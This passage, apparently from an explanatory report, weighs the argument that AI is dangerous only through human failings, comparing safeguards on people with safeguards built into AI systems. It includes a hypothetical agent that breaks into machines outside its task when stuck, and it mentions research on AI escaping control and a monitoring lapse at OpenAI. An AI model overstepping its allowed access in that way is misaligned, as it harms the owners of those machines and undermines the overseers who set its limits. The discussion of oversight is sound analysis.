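Swoboda and colleagues doubt that human failings are always necessary. Suppose one team publishes a way to make AI agents more persistent, another publishes a way for agents to share what they learn, and a third makes agents cheap to run. Each step is reasonable, and none of the teams knows about the others, but the steps together may produce something dangerous. AI systems that do research could also contribute steps that no person chose.

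A defender of the argument can fairly answer that somebody should have been watching how the pieces fitted together, and that handing research to machines without supervision is reckless. But if the defender can always find a human failing by going back far enough, the claim that AI is dangerous only through human failings is true by definition and gives no guidance.

The best reply is to define a failing before looking at the cases, for example as a breach of a standard that a competent person could have met with the knowledge available at the time. The July attack would count, because OpenAI had neglected monitoring that its own researchers thought important. A lawyer's failure to check a chatbot's citations would also count. The three research teams would probably not count, so evidence could now show the claim to be false.

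This narrower definition leaves out dangers that nobody could have foreseen, and somebody still has to work on those. It also makes the standard depend on what researchers know about AI. A developer can't be careless about a warning sign that no one has discovered, and finding such signs takes research on how AI systems might escape control. Swoboda and colleagues similarly say that finding out which human failings matter most may require the very research that proponents of the argument consider unnecessary.

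### Whether people can improve enough, and in time

Another objection is that human failings may be too hard to correct. Swoboda and colleagues note that two leading AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, judge the danger so differently that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent AI, so people could not learn from their mistakes.

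A defender can reply that safety has seldom depended on making people wiser. Pilots still forget things, but checklists catch many of their lapses. Price also mentions cockpit checklists, but as a remedy for familiar risks. People wrote them after things had gone wrong, and it is harder to write one for a danger that has never occurred.

The defender's stronger reply is that the people who would make AI systems safe have the same failings as everyone else. If executives are too biased to judge whether a system is ready, its engineers may be too biased to judge whether their safety technique works. This is true, but it is a reason to avoid relying on either group alone, not to neglect the technical work.

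The remaining objection is that people can do both kinds of work at once. The defender's best answer is that money and skilled people are scarce, as Richards and colleagues stress, so whatever goes to one kind of work is lost to the other. Swoboda and colleagues respond that anyone who thinks doing both would cost too much should provide evidence. The two kinds of work also draw partly on different people, since an expert in company law could rarely do research on neural networks. Where they compete, the defender has to show that an extra million dollars would reduce the danger more if spent on addressing human failings. That may well be true at first, but it is less likely to stay true as the budget grows, because the cheapest improvements usually come first.

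### Safeguards against a reckless release

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that looks after its customers' computers. In tests, the agent sometimes breaks into machines outside its task when it gets stuck. The engineers ask for three more months, but a rival is about to launch, so the chief executive releases the agent without waiting. She is being reckless rather than malicious, and recklessness is one of the moral frailties in the argument.

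Managers overruled engineers in much the same way before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986. Price recounts how engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Their managers at first recommended a delay, then gave in when NASA officials objected. The seals failed and seven people died. Giving the engineers a veto would have kept the shuttle on the ground that day without improving the seals, while a better seal would have worked whoever made the decision.

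The company's possible safeguards divide in the same way.

| Stage | Safeguards that work on people | Safeguards that work on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Protection for staff who report problems | Training the agent to stop and ask for help when it is stuck |
| Decision to release | A veto for the safety engineers, an outside auditor, personal liability for executives | None, since the agent has no part in the decision |
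| Use by customers | Staff on duty who may withdraw the agent | No access to outside machines, and an automatic cut-off |
| Theft of a copy | Criminal law | Whatever caution training has built into the copy |

Only the safeguards on people can stop the agent's release. Once thousands of customers are running the agent, nobody can approve each of its actions, so the limits have to be in the software. The employee on duty may also be too slow, as OpenAI's staff allegedly were in September 2026. But safeguards in the software depend on people too, because an executive who ignores her engineers can have the automatic cut-off disabled.

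Some invented figures show how the two kinds of safeguard combine. Let *r* be the share of releases that are reckless, *a* the chance that a recklessly released agent does serious harm, and *b* the same chance for a carefully released one. Then

chance of serious harm per release = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

If *r* is 20%, *a* is 10% and *b* is 1%, the chance is 0.02 + 0.008, or 2.8%.

| What changes | Chance of serious harm |
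|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% |
| Half as many reckless releases | 1.9% |
| Agents half as dangerous, however the company releases them | 1.4% |
| No reckless releases at all | 1.0% |
| Half as many reckless releases and agents half as dangerous | 0.95% |

With these figures, halving both problems does slightly better than eliminating recklessness, which no law has ever done. The 1% that would remain without recklessness comes from agents that careful people tested and approved. A defender of the frailty argument could call that a human failing too, because the tests should have been better. But the company could reduce that 1% only by improving the agent or finding better ways to test it, and both are work on the system.
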